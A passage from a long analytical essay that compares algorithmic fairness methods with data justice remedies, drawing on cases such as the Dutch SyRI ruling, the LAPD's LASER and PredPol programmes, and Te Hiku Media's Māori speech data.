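This defence is sensible but narrower than it seems. Hertweck and colleagues use "structural injustice" to mean departures from the ideal that are unevenly distributed, as far as a system's data can show, whereas Iris Marion Young used it to mean the processes that produce such patterns. Hertweck and colleagues acknowledge that they set aside power and procedure, and they warn against treating a good result as proof of justice.

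### What happens after the decision

Green's objection to formal fairness applies even to a score that predicts reoffending perfectly. Such a score would satisfy both sides in the COMPAS dispute. But Green argues that segregation and poverty have left Black Americans at higher risk of committing crimes, so a court using the score would still detain a larger share of Black defendants. People who are detained lose their freedom, are more likely to be convicted and find less work afterwards, so using the score would add to the existing inequality.

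Green proposes two kinds of reform. Governments can reduce the differences in risk that exist before a decision, for example through better schools, welfare and housing. They can also reduce the harm that a high score does. He asks whether an algorithm would help only after considering these reforms. If a decision neither reflects nor worsens a social hierarchy, he accepts the ordinary fairness measures.

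In the earlier welfare office example, the score wrongly flagged 60 of 900 honest applicants in the north and 120 of 800 in the south. If a flag stops payments for 30 days, honest northerners lose an average of two days of payments and honest southerners lose four and a half. Under the downstream reform, the office keeps paying during its checks, and neither group loses any payments. The false positive rates are still 6.7 and 15 percent, so an auditor who looked only at those rates would see no improvement.

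The measures still conflict mathematically, even though Green's title describes an escape from that conflict. Southern applicants still face more investigations, but the remaining unfairness harms them less, which is probably what they care about most.

The office could go further and use a high score to offer help with the form. Green cites programmes that support high-risk defendants instead of detaining them, which have improved defendants' well-being and reduced reoffending. But if help were so scarce that the office could assist only the people it flagged, the harm would fall on those the score missed, 40 in the north and 80 in the south, and the office would need a different fairness measure. Some claimants might also not want a caseworker's help.

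For university admissions, Green would improve schools and create more ways to live comfortably without a degree, so that being rejected mattered less. Both reforms seem better than fighting over the 90 percent figure, but they don't help an admissions office decide which current applicants to accept.

*Structural Interventions and the Dynamics of Inequality*, by Zhang and Hosoi (2024), turns the downstream argument into a mathematical model. A bank approves everyone whose chance of repaying on time is above some threshold. If an approved borrower pays on time, her chance next time rises by an amount k. If she pays late, it falls by c times k, so c is the severity of the penalty. People whom the bank rejects stay where they are. For an approved borrower with a repayment chance of p, the expected change is:

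**k × p − c × k × (1 − p)**

The table gives the result when k is five percentage points.

| Borrower's chance of paying on time | Expected change if the penalty is twice the gain (c = 2) | Expected change if the penalty is half the gain (c = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | +3.5 points | +4.25 points |
| 70% | +0.5 points | +2.75 points |
| 60% | −1 point | +2 points |

Under the harsh penalty, the gap between the borrowers at 90 and 60 percent grows by 4.5 points on average if the bank approves both, and by 3.5 if it rejects the weaker one. Moving the threshold can stop the gap from growing only if the bank also rejects the stronger borrower, which helps nobody. Philosophers call this levelling down. With the milder penalty, the gap still grows at first, by 2.25 points, but the weaker borrower is now improving, and the stronger one will soon reach the maximum of 100 percent.

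Zhang and Hosoi prove the general version for two groups. If the advantaged group's repayment chances are higher across the whole range, and nobody has yet reached 0 or 100 percent, no common threshold can narrow the gap between the group averages. A fairness rule that works only through the threshold therefore can't narrow the gap either, unless it makes the advantaged group worse off.

They then compared changing the threshold with cutting the penalty, using estimated repayment risks for Black and white mortgage applicants in Massachusetts. When the penalty was larger than the gain and a policymaker could cut it a lot, it was best to cut it equally for everyone. In some of the paper's other simulations, a policymaker who cared mainly about total benefit did best by cutting the penalty only for the disadvantaged group, which had more to gain. After the Digital Equity Act ruling, a US government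 that cut penalties by race would probably lose in court, but an equal cut would not raise that problem.

The model can show that adjusting an algorithm cannot work in some situations, but not how common those situations are. The Massachusetts estimates rely on four facts about each loan, and the model reassesses every household in every round, which no bank does. Still, its main intervention is possible in practice. Lenders can let people postpone payments during a crisis, as many did in the pandemic, and credit agencies could take fewer points off for one late payment.

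### Measuring places as well as people

Someone who wants to change upstream conditions needs to know which ones are bad, but most fairness datasets don't include them. In *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants*, Tang, London and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should measure features of places and institutions in addition to individual traits such as race and sex. School funding per pupil is a good example of such a social determinant, because everyone in an area shares it and public decisions largely determine it. A government can improve school funding, whereas a postcode only labels the area.

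Tang and colleagues give a theoretical reason for this with another admissions model. It has a rich district and a poor one, with minority applicants concentrated in the poor one, and it assumes that applicants' preparation depends only on their district. A selective college reserves some places for minority applicants. A white applicant from the poor district went to the same bad schools as her Black neighbours, but she has to compete with white applicants from the rich district for the remaining places. They prove that she can face a higher admission standard than a minority applicant from the rich district. This is more likely when quotas are larger and, less intuitively, when the differences between the districts are smaller, so a quota can become a worse tool as conditions improve.

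Tang and colleagues acknowledge that the model leaves out racism inside schools. This is a big omission from an argument about race, because a Black student and a white student at the same school don't always get the same education.

Their data is more persuasive on the narrower point that people of the same race and sex live in very different circumstances. In California, Black women in the least deprived areas had a median income of $38,000, compared with $18,800 in the most deprived areas. The comparison is partly circular because the deprivation index takes income into account. People who earn more can also move to less deprived areas.

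Tang and colleagues also studied about 45,000 patients of an American health system that used one breast screening guideline in all its regions. White women in poorer areas had their first screening more than three years later, on average, than white women in richer areas. A comparison by race alone would have missed this. In a simulation of 10,000 screenings in the poor region, switching to the rich region's pattern raised early detections from 1,367 to 1,461, about 7 percent. The researchers don't claim to know what caused the delay.

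Deprivation could be treated as one more trait in the usual formulas, but Tang and colleagues object that those formulas try to make a prediction robust to differences between places, when the aim should be to find differences that somebody can remove. They are right about the aim, but measuring a difference does not ensure that anyone will remove it. The welfare office could instead use a deprivation index to decide where to send investigators. The Turing Institute's data justice project also criticised statistics that describe people only by what they lack, and a deprivation index does this.

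### Evidence that depends on an injustice

Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti (2025), in *Evidence Without Injustice*, focus mainly on whether an office uses such an index to help or to punish. They compare two ways of deciding where to send police. One predicts crime from past crime records. The other uses cameras, spread evenly across the city, to find suspects after somebody reports a violent crime. Both send more officers to minority neighbourhoods, and innocent residents there bear more of the mistakes. Yet many people find the predictions less fair than the cameras, and the usual fairness measures don't explain why.

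They explain this with a test that starts from what makes a piece of evidence informative. If that mechanism is part of an injustice, the test asks whether the evidence would still be informative in a similar world without the injustice. A camera would still record an attacker in a just city. Past crime in a neighbourhood would often do much less to help the police predict future crime, because the two are linked through segregation, poor schools and unemployment. Past crime at a busy railway station would still be informative, because thieves go there for the crowds.

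If evidence fails the test, that is a reason for caution about using it to punish people and an extra reason to use it to help them. Loi and colleagues apply this to an expensive drug. If diabetes makes the drug less effective, doctors may take that into account even where poverty caused the diabetes, because diabetes would have the same effect in a just world. If homeless patients do badly because they can't store the drug or get to appointments, the hospital should help with storage and transport before it considers refusing treatment.

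In the welfare office's case, a missing payslip probably passes the test, but a southern address fails if it predicts errors only because investigators spent twenty years looking for them in the south.

The most serious difficulty is that people have to agree on what the injustice is and what the world would look like without it. Loi and colleagues reply that reasonable confidence is enough, and for cameras and fingerprints it clearly is. A criminal record is a harder case because, as they acknowledge, the result depends on why past offending predicts future offending, which criminologists could disagree about for years.

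The test can also conflict with European law. A student whose parents live two streets away can easily pretend to have moved out, and that would also be true in a just society. DUO's distance criterion therefore arguably passes the test. But it burdened students with a migration background far more than others, and under European law the agency would have to justify that disparity.

### Purpose, ownership and refusal

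Data justice writers also ask what a system is for, who controls it and whether people may refuse it. The table compares the methods on those questions.

| Method | Can it question the purpose? | Can it question who owns or controls the system? | Does it cover refusal by the people affected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fazelpour and Lipton | Yes, by asking what an organisation should aim for and whether it should use machine learning | Partly, by asking who is responsible for a problem | No |
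| Green | Yes, and the answer may be to use no algorithm | Partly, through democratic decisions about algorithms and policy | Only through those decisions |
| Zhang and Hosoi | No, the bank's aim is fixed | No, a policymaker sets the threshold and the penalty | No |
| Tang and colleagues | Only indirectly, by showing what else a government could fix | No | No |
| Loi and colleagues | Partly, by separating punishment from support | No | No, they set community consent aside |

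Green comes closest to the data justice position. He wants communities and social movements to be at the centre of reform and the public to decide whether to use an algorithm at all. But this part of his proposal is a political argument that does not rely on any fairness measure.

Researchers could extend fairness measures to cover some aspects of structural injustice. For instance, they could compare error rates and delays under public and private ownership. They could also measure what happens to people who refuse a risk score. If an applicant who declines the score waits 60 days for her money and everyone else waits ten, refusing delays her money by 50 days. An auditor can check whether poorer people face this delay more often, but can't decide whether applicants ought to have the right to refuse.

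There is still little evidence for the methods. They rest on philosophical argument, mathematical models, simulations and descriptive data, and none of the five papers tests its method in a working agency. The downstream reforms have the most evidence, although they were policy changes that didn't require a new fairness measure. Some American jurisdictions have stopped seeking detention for minor and non-violent charges and, according to research that Green cites, saw no increase in reoffending.

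If the welfare office stopped suspending payments during its checks, honest claimants would be better off within a month. The claimants' union would probably welcome that, but it would still have no say in whether the office renewed its contract for the software.

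## What data justice asks institutions to do, and how it has worked

One of the main remedies in data justice is to give people power over decisions that affect them, as a vote on the software contract would do for claimants. Data justice writers also want institutions to refuse or stop using some systems, groups to own or look after data about themselves, and the public to control what institutions use data for.

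At the welfare office, refusing the score would mean investigators choose cases some other way, or check fewer of them. Power over decisions would give claimants seats on a panel that can block the contract, not just comment on it. Under collective stewardship, a body answerable to claimants would hold the case files, and the software company would have to ask it for access. Public control of purposes would let the city council or the voters decide what the office looks for, so they could tell it to find people who are paid too little. These remedies can conflict, because voters may want a fraud score that a panel of claimants would block.

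### Sixty-one cancelled systems

Refusal is the easiest remedy to study because it leaves a public record. In the Data Justice Lab study *Automating Public Services*, Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022) list 61 automated systems that authorities in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand paused, cancelled or banned. They asked experts for examples and searched news reports and government documents, then studied 12 cases in detail and interviewed 23 people. Of the 61 systems, 32 concerned policing or the courts and 12 concerned welfare and benefit fraud.

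Authorities stopped 31 of the systems after putting them into use, and another 12 during development or after a trial. The remaining 18 cases were bans or moratoriums made in advance, many of them on face recognition. Redden and colleagues recorded every factor that seemed to influence each decision, so the numbers in the table add up to more than 61.

| Factor in the decision | Systems |
|---|---|
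| Government doubts about effectiveness | 31 |
| Criticism or protest by civil society | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical government review | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |
| Problems with procurement or ownership | 6 |
| Other | 5 |
| Company withdrew the system | 3 |

Officials most often doubted whether the system worked, as in Amsterdam. Their own concerns about privacy or fairness were a factor less than half as often. Of the 19 cases counted as "legal action", nine were city councils passing bans and ten were legal challenges. Eight of the challenges succeeded, one was still pending and one ended before a court reviewed it.

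The study can't show how often protest works, because its list leaves out systems that survived protests. It also leaves out systems that agencies dropped without telling anyone, so it probably exaggerates the role of journalists and campaigners. Few governments kept public registers of their automated systems, so nobody could calculate what share had been cancelled.

Many of the cancellations also came late. Australia's "robodebt" scheme sent thousands of people incorrect demands to repay benefits and ran for nearly four years, despite critical reviews and press coverage. People who received a demand had to prove they didn't owe the money. Redden and colleagues want to reverse this burden, so that an agency must show that a system is lawful, safe and effective before using it, and must explain how it will avoid the failures of similar systems elsewhere.

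New Zealand came closer to an early refusal. Its government considered scoring children under two for their risk of abuse or neglect, so that social workers could offer their families help. Officials made the model public, and academics pointed out that its most important inputs were stand-ins for poverty. In 2015 a new minister, Anne Tolley, stopped the project before a planned observational study. The project's purpose wasn't the only objection. Neil Ballantyne, who researched the decision, thinks one difficulty was that more than half of the newly identified families would have been false positives.

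Refusing a system protects people in one place, but the supplier can look for another customer. Some of the New Zealand model's developers went on to build similar tools elsewhere, including in Allegheny County in the United States. In London, Hackney Council dropped a system for scoring families in 2019 because the data was too poor, but London Councils, which represents the city's local authorities, went on promoting the supplier's predictive technology during the pandemic.

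Ordinary evaluation can also lead an institution to stop using a data system. The German state of Baden-Württemberg tried software that predicted burglaries, consulted a data protection officer from the start and had the Max Planck Institute evaluate it. The evaluators found the software moderately effective in cities and ineffective in the countryside. The interior minister ended the project in 2019 because the money could do more good elsewhere in police work. There had been very little protest, so the case supports Redden and colleagues' call for independent review more than the idea that change has to come from social movements.

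### The ruling against SyRI

Courts can force an institution to stop using a data system. The best-known example in this field is SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie), a Dutch system that linked files from different public bodies to find people worth investigating for benefit fraud, tax fraud or breaches of labour law. A group of agencies would ask the social affairs ministry to run a project, usually in one neighbourhood. An agency replaced the names in the files with pseudonyms and compared the files with a risk model. Each warning sign added points, and unlikely signs added more. Analysts then examined the cases above a cutoff, and the ministry issued "risk reports" on those that still looked suspicious, but nobody told the people concerned.

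Human rights lawyers, privacy groups, an association of psychotherapy practices and two writers sued the state, and the trade union federation FNV joined them. In February 2020 The Hague District Court (2020) ruled that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights.

The court first decided that fighting fraud was important enough to justify an interference with private life, citing the state's uncontested estimate of half a billion to one billion euros a year in welfare fraud. The claimants argued that SyRI projects hadn't produced results, but the court didn't require proof in advance that the system worked.

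The court then asked whether the law struck a fair balance between that aim and people's privacy, and ruled that it didn't. The state hadn't disclosed the risk model or the evidence for its warning signs, so neither the judges nor a person under suspicion could check them. The state confirmed that it had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts, and the court saw a risk that the model would pick out people for being poor or having an immigrant background. Without seeing the model, the court couldn't tell whether the safeguards were good enough. The law also let the ministry use so many kinds of data that the judges found it "hard to imagine" any that it excluded. No independent body reviewed projects beforehand.

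The ruling removed SyRI's legal basis, and the government didn't appeal. No ethics review described so far has achieved as much against an institution that wanted to keep its system. The judges objected to secrecy and weak safeguards, but said that risk profiles are not unlawful in themselves. They also let the general rule on sharing data between agencies stand, and refused to order the state to publish its models or destroy the data. OpenGlobalRights' *Landmark judgment from Netherlands on digital welfare states* welcomes the judgment but regrets that the court accepted fraud detection as a "pressing social need".

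In 2024, the Dutch parliament gave final approval to a law that lets partnerships of public bodies pool data to fight crime and fraud. Opponents had long called the bill "Super SyRI". The ruling against SyRI stopped that system and set conditions for its successors, but the government could still link files to look for fraud.

Not everything the claimants argued for would have helped people on benefits. They suggested that the state could prevent fraud by demanding more proof when people apply, which would make later investigations unnecessary. That would protect privacy after the decision, but someone who has trouble finding her payslips might never get the benefit.

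### Predictive policing in Los Angeles

The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, a community group formed in 2011, wanted to end two programmes rather than improve them. One was Operation LASER, which the Los Angeles police first used in 2011. Under its later rules, a person received five points for being on parole or probation, five for being listed as a gang member, five for each recent arrest for a violent crime and five for each recent incident involving a gun. Each "quality" contact with the police added one point. The 12 people with the most points in each police area went on a list that officers could use to seek them out.

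A man on probation with one recent violent arrest and three such contacts would have 13 points. If officers looked for him because of his score and stopped him again, it might rise to 14. The department told investigators that only contacts linked to guns were meant to count, but none of the documents it handed over defined the term.

The other programme, PredPol, scored places. It used ten years of crime reports to predict where thefts of and from vehicles would happen in the next 12 hours, and marked squares 500 feet wide for officers to patrol. Its method came from a model of earthquake aftershocks, and one of its founders was an anthropologist at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA).

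The coalition sued for public records, collected residents' accounts of heavy policing and sent people to the Police Commission's weekly meetings. It also pressured UCLA through staff and students. In 2018 it called for an official investigation, and that August the commission ordered one. *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General, 2019) found that police areas chose "chronic offenders" inconsistently and without central supervision. Crime had fallen overall where police presence had risen, but the results varied so much by area and period that the review warned against drawing strong conclusions.

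The department ended LASER in April 2019, a month after the review appeared. It stopped using PredPol in April 2020, and the police chief cited the financial pressure of the pandemic. The coalition credits years of protest for both decisions. Its case is strong for LASER, since it had demanded the review that exposed the programme's problems. Protest plausibly contributed to the PredPol decision too, but its effect is harder to separate from that of the budget cuts.

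The review is less clear about the harm. Most people on the lists had few or no contacts with the police, and officers usually spent little time in the marked zones. The residents could still be right, because a few places did get long or repeated visits, and the records often didn't show why. Comparing stops and arrests before and after the programmes ended would be more informative, but the poor records make that difficult.

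The police continued to use data after ending both programs. When they ended LASER, they planned to return to strategies that concentrate officers in high-crime areas, according to Courthouse News. The month they dropped PredPol, they announced Data-Informed Community-Focused Policing and promised to use data to "measure results, improve efficiency, and provide overall accountability". An essay published by the Social Science Research Council argues that this kind of reform has made the harm of police technology more durable.

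Campaigners have a similar complaint about moderate reform groups. In the LPE Project's *Co-optation and Counterinsurgency in Surveillance Reform*, they recall that the Vera Institute of Justice, a nonprofit, had promoted LASER as a model for other cities, and that the police cited this endorsement to defend the programme. The endorsement helped the police defend a bad system, which supports the suspicion that reviews can do active harm. But this is only one case, and the Inspector General's review had the opposite effect.

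The dispute has since moved to cameras that read licence plates. On July 11, 2026 the police announced that they had stopped working with Flock Safety, a company that supplies such cameras. Three days later the Police Commission approved suspending the cameras until there was more oversight and public input, according to *LA Police Commission OKs Suspension of Flock Cameras Amid Contract Talks* (2026). But the police were already negotiating a new contract, as Barajas (2026) reported in *Want to weigh in on LAPD's use of license plate readers?* By the end of August the coalition was turning to "real time crime centers", which combine plate readings with other live data, according to the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition's *WEEKLY UPDATE 08/31* (2026).

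The campaign ended two programmes in about a decade and helped make police data a public issue. But a coalition of volunteers has to start again with each new product, while the police department has a permanent budget and staff.

### Data that a community controls

Indigenous groups have tried to secure more lasting control. For generations, governments and researchers collected data about them, often without their agreement and sometimes to take their land. In 2019 the Global Indigenous Data Alliance, a network of Indigenous researchers and organisations, published the CARE principles:

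- Collective benefit: Indigenous peoples should gain from the use of their data.
- Authority to control: they should govern data about their people, lands and resources.
- Responsibility: those who use the data should show how it supports Indigenous peoples' self-determination.
- Ethics: Indigenous peoples' rights and well-being should be the main concern throughout, including in later uses.

The CARE principles complement the earlier FAIR principles, under which scientists should make data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. A researcher could satisfy FAIR by putting a tribe's health records in a well-organised public database, but under CARE the tribe could refuse.

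In 2018 Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, wanted software that could transcribe te reo Māori, the Māori language. It asked speakers to record themselves reading phrases, and in ten days about 2,500 people contributed more than 300 hours of speech, enough to train a working system. Te Hiku considers itself the guardian of the recordings rather than their owner, and it wrote a licence based on kaitiakitanga, a Māori principle of guardianship. Under the licence, Te Hiku decides who may use the data and expects the use to benefit Māori. It has turned down outside companies that wanted the recordings.

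People who might have refused a technology company gave recordings of their voices to an organisation they knew, and Te Hiku got a useful product without giving up control. In this case collective control made more data available, which counters the worry that it would only hinder innovation.

But a community that guards its own collection can't stop others from gathering similar material. In 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recognition system trained on recordings from the internet, including nearly 1,400 hours of te reo Māori. Te Hiku's staff objected that nobody had asked Māori for permission. Te Hiku's licence covered only its own recordings, and keeping a language out of every dataset would take a law or an agreement that large companies accept.

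Te Hiku's example is also hard to apply to welfare data. The organization had served its community for decades, and speakers chose whether to contribute. Welfare claimants have to provide their data to receive benefits, often have little in common except needing money, and may leave the system within months. A trust could hold their data, but someone would have to decide who counts as a member and who chooses the trustees.

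### Public decisions about purpose

City bans on face recognition are the clearest attempts at public control over what data systems are used for. Redden and colleagues counted 13 American cities with such bans, usually after years of campaigning. Unlike a bias audit, a ban stops the police from using even a product that passes an accuracy test. But a council can reverse its decision. New Orleans restricted police use of face recognition in 2020, then allowed it again for investigations of violent crime in 2022, when residents were worried about a rise in murders.

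Public opposition can also stop a system with a fair aim, as it did in Boston. School officials there used an algorithm to plan bus routes and make pick-up times more equitable. The American Civil Liberties Union called the effort admirable, but officials hadn't involved parents from the start, and the new schedules surprised families. After protests, officials dropped the plan and began to work on new schedules with parents, which left the old, less equitable timetable in place for longer.

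In German workplaces with a works council, which employees elect, the employer generally needs the council's agreement before introducing technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. So workers there don't have to organise a new campaign for every product. Dencik cites research finding that workplaces with this kind of shared control, which is common in Germany and Sweden, are much better equipped to deal with the injustices of data systems. Benefit claimants have nothing similar. The nearest equivalent would be a panel with the legal power to withhold agreement.

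### Dencik's criticism from within

Dencik, who helped to found the field, thinks institutions have taken up data justice in a form that serves their own interests. European digital policy has long had two aims, to build a common market for technology and to correct the market's failures. Concerns about justice fit into it most easily as rights for individual consumers and citizens. The General Data Protection Regulation lets people ask what data an organisation holds about them. The AI Act sorts systems by risk and requires safeguards for the riskier ones. Some reformers also want "data trusts", in which an independent body manages people's data on their behalf.

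Dencik accepts that some of these measures deal with important problems, but objects that they treat harm as something that happens to individuals and can be fixed with better technology, more data or a better market. Safeguards can then reduce public anger and make a system look legitimate, so that companies can invest in it with less resistance. On this account, people who demand data justice may help to legitimise the systems they oppose.

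The answer draws on the philosopher G. A. Cohen, whose book *Rescuing Justice and Equality* (2008) gave Dencik's article its title. John Rawls had allowed some people to earn more than others if the incentive made the worst-off better off. Cohen asked why talented people who believed in equality would need the incentive. He concluded that justice depends on how people treat one another in all parts of life, as well as on the rules of public institutions. By that reasoning, managers at the welfare office's software company must do more than obey the data protection rules and leave justice to the regulator.

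Dencik combines this with two older traditions. Marxist and socialist writers ask who gains from a social arrangement and at whose expense, which draws attention to who owns the systems that collect and organise data. Feminist writers such as Young and Fraser ask what choices people actually have, and want those who suffer an injustice to help define it. Both traditions start from relationships between people rather than from individual rights. Dencik concludes by calling for collective action, such as unions organising workers instead of only helping them request their data.

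One of Dencik's examples is the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition's "algorithmic ecology", a way of mapping the institutions, interests and beliefs around an algorithm. For PredPol, such a map would include the police, the company and UCLA as well as the software. This is useful to campaigners because they can put pressure on each of these organizations.

SyRI is a difficult case for Dencik's argument. The claimants won by relying on an individual right to privacy, and the ruling ended a system that was used only in poor neighbourhoods. Organisations brought the case, so collective action and individual rights worked together. But the outcome also supports the criticism of rights, because the government could treat the judgment as a list of safeguards to add next time. The article analyses policy and doesn't test whether people who have data rights become less likely to organise. If they organise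 more because the rights give them evidence, the case for moving away from rights would be much weaker.

### How much guidance officials get

An official who has to pick 2,000 applications by Friday may find little use for advice to challenge unequal power, because it doesn't help her decide where to set the cutoff or whether to investigate a particular man with a missing payslip. Algorithmic fairness at least gives her a number to calculate.

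Some data justice proposals are more practical than their critics suggest. Redden and colleagues want agencies to assess the combined effect of all the systems that score the same people. Suppose a mother's file goes through separate systems for welfare fraud, child protection and housing, and each wrongly flags 5 percent of people like her. If the errors are independent, her chance of at least one wrongful flag is about 14 percent. Separate audits of the three systems would each show only a 5 percent rate. A wealthier family not scored by any of these systems would face no risk of a wrongful flag from them. To reduce the combined risk, an official could limit how many systems may score one household.

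Dencik also draws on Amartya Sen's view that people can compare real options without first agreeing on a perfect society. The official doesn't need a theory of the just welfare state to see that honest claimants are better off if payments continue during a check. But the comparison gets harder when each option hurts different people. In those cases the advice is mostly about who should decide, which doesn't tell the official which option to choose.

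### Who speaks for the people affected

A panel of claimants may not represent claimants as a whole, because people who join are likely to have more time and confidence than most, and perhaps stronger opinions. The manager of Amsterdam's pilot made a similar complaint about the Participation Council. In the SyRI case, the court heard the privacy groups' claims but refused to hear those of the Landelijke Cliëntenraad, the national council that represents people who use benefits agencies.

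A city could choose panel members by lot from everyone who claimed in the past two years, pay them for their time and interview people who decline to serve. This would probably produce a better sample than inviting established organisations, though the members might know less about the system. It also makes sense to ask how representative the existing decision-makers are, since claimants didn't choose the software company or the fraud managers either, and both usually have more influence. A panel's representativeness matters more if it gets a veto, since an unrepresentative panel that only gives advice can do less damage.

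Officials can use the public's advice to legitimise something they have already decided. In July 2026, residents of Los Angeles could comment on licence plate readers while the police negotiated the next contract. One test of whether such a consultation is genuine is whether the agency has named a person or body that would have to stop the project if everyone said no. If it hasn't, it is probably asking the public only about the details.

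### Going back to human judgement

Cancelling an algorithm can return people to the biased judgement it was meant to replace, as happened in Amsterdam. Michigan's unemployment agency stopped using its automated system for fraud assessments after it wrongly accused thousands of people, and in 2017 the state legislature required people to make them instead. Redden and colleagues acknowledge that human assessment has its own bias, but argue that claimants can at least discuss a decision with a person.

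Scale is a stronger reason to return to human judgement, because a badly designed program can send thousands of false accusations before anyone notices. But many small errors by caseworkers can add up to as much harm.

The case for ending an algorithm is stronger when data justice writers also propose changing the task it was used for. If a benefits office stops scoring applicants but tells caseworkers to find the same number of suspects, claimants may gain nothing. If it investigates fewer people, or has staff help applicants correct mistakes, there is less room for anyone's bias to do harm. A campaign that demands only the end of an algorithm should therefore be able to say what the office will do instead.

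### What "justice" means

Data justice also depends on political ideas that many people reject. The meaning of "justice" is unsettled in human-computer interaction, a neighbouring field that studies how people use computers. In the conceptual paper *Mapping justice as a plural and contested concept in human-computer interaction*, Rydenfelt and Nelimarkka (2026) sort Western thought into six conceptions of a just distribution. They point out that researchers in the field mostly use one of the six, "social justice", and that some papers don't define it. The last column of the table applies each conception to the invented welfare office.

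| Conception | A just distribution follows | What its supporters might want from the office |
|---|---|---|
| Capitalism | Free exchange and individual achievement | Lower taxes and less public welfare |
| Socialism | People's needs, usually assessed collectively | A search for people who get too little |
| Fundamental rights | Equal basic rights and liberties | Privacy and a fair hearing for every claimant |
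| Utilitarianism | The greatest total well-being | Checks whose benefits outweigh the distress they cause |
| Communitarianism | The values of a particular community | Rules that match local ideas of who deserves help |
| Social justice | Needs that groups, especially marginalised ones, define themselves | Claimants' own account of what is wrong |

The map is rough. For instance, it groups fundamental rights, which people have simply by being human, with the conceptions based on achievement. But it shows that a person can reject data justice and still care about justice. It also shows a tension in Dencik's proposal, which draws on both socialism and social justice. If an expert survey found that claimants most needed job training, but the claimants wanted higher payments, the two traditions could support different policies. The versions of data justice also differ on who should decide.

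Rydenfelt and Nelimarkka worry that people with other views will fall silent if a field treats one conception of justice as obvious. They propose that researchers state which conception they are using. This would help, and it should apply to data ethics too, because choosing a fairness measure or accepting a fraud target also relies on a contested idea of justice.

People can sometimes agree on a remedy without agreeing on a theory. The privacy groups, psychotherapists and trade unionists who opposed SyRI probably had different ideas about the welfare state, but they all wanted to end the use of a secret risk model. This kind of agreement works best when the goal is to stop something. The groups would have disagreed again if they had needed to decide what should replace SyRI.

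### Where participation is dangerous

Most of these remedies assume that people can criticise the government safely. Akbari, who raised this problem, also objects that data justice proposals ignore how datafication has affected people's ability to choose. In Akbari's view, many participatory projects only let people leave an organisation or complain to it, the options that the economist Albert Hirschman called "exit" and "voice".

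A welfare claimant who needs the money can't really leave the system, even in a democracy. Under an authoritarian government, speaking out may do harm, because the police can use a list of the people who came to a public meeting on surveillance. A claimants' panel there might include only people the government trusts, and its approval would make the system look legitimate abroad.

In such countries the older privacy tools deserve more credit than early data justice writers gave them. Encryption may let a union organise without its members being arrested, even though it doesn't redistribute power. Collecting less data can also protect people whom no court would help. Foreign governments could restrict exports of surveillance technology, though this would depend on their domestic politics.

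Akbari's own proposal, "rehumanisation", draws on postcolonial writers and on the Brazilian educator Paulo Freire, who thought that oppressed people should learn to analyse their situation together instead of just receiving instruction. It addresses what happens to people when an institution treats them as entries in a file. But such lessons can attract police attention, and they would take years to help someone whose payments stopped this month.
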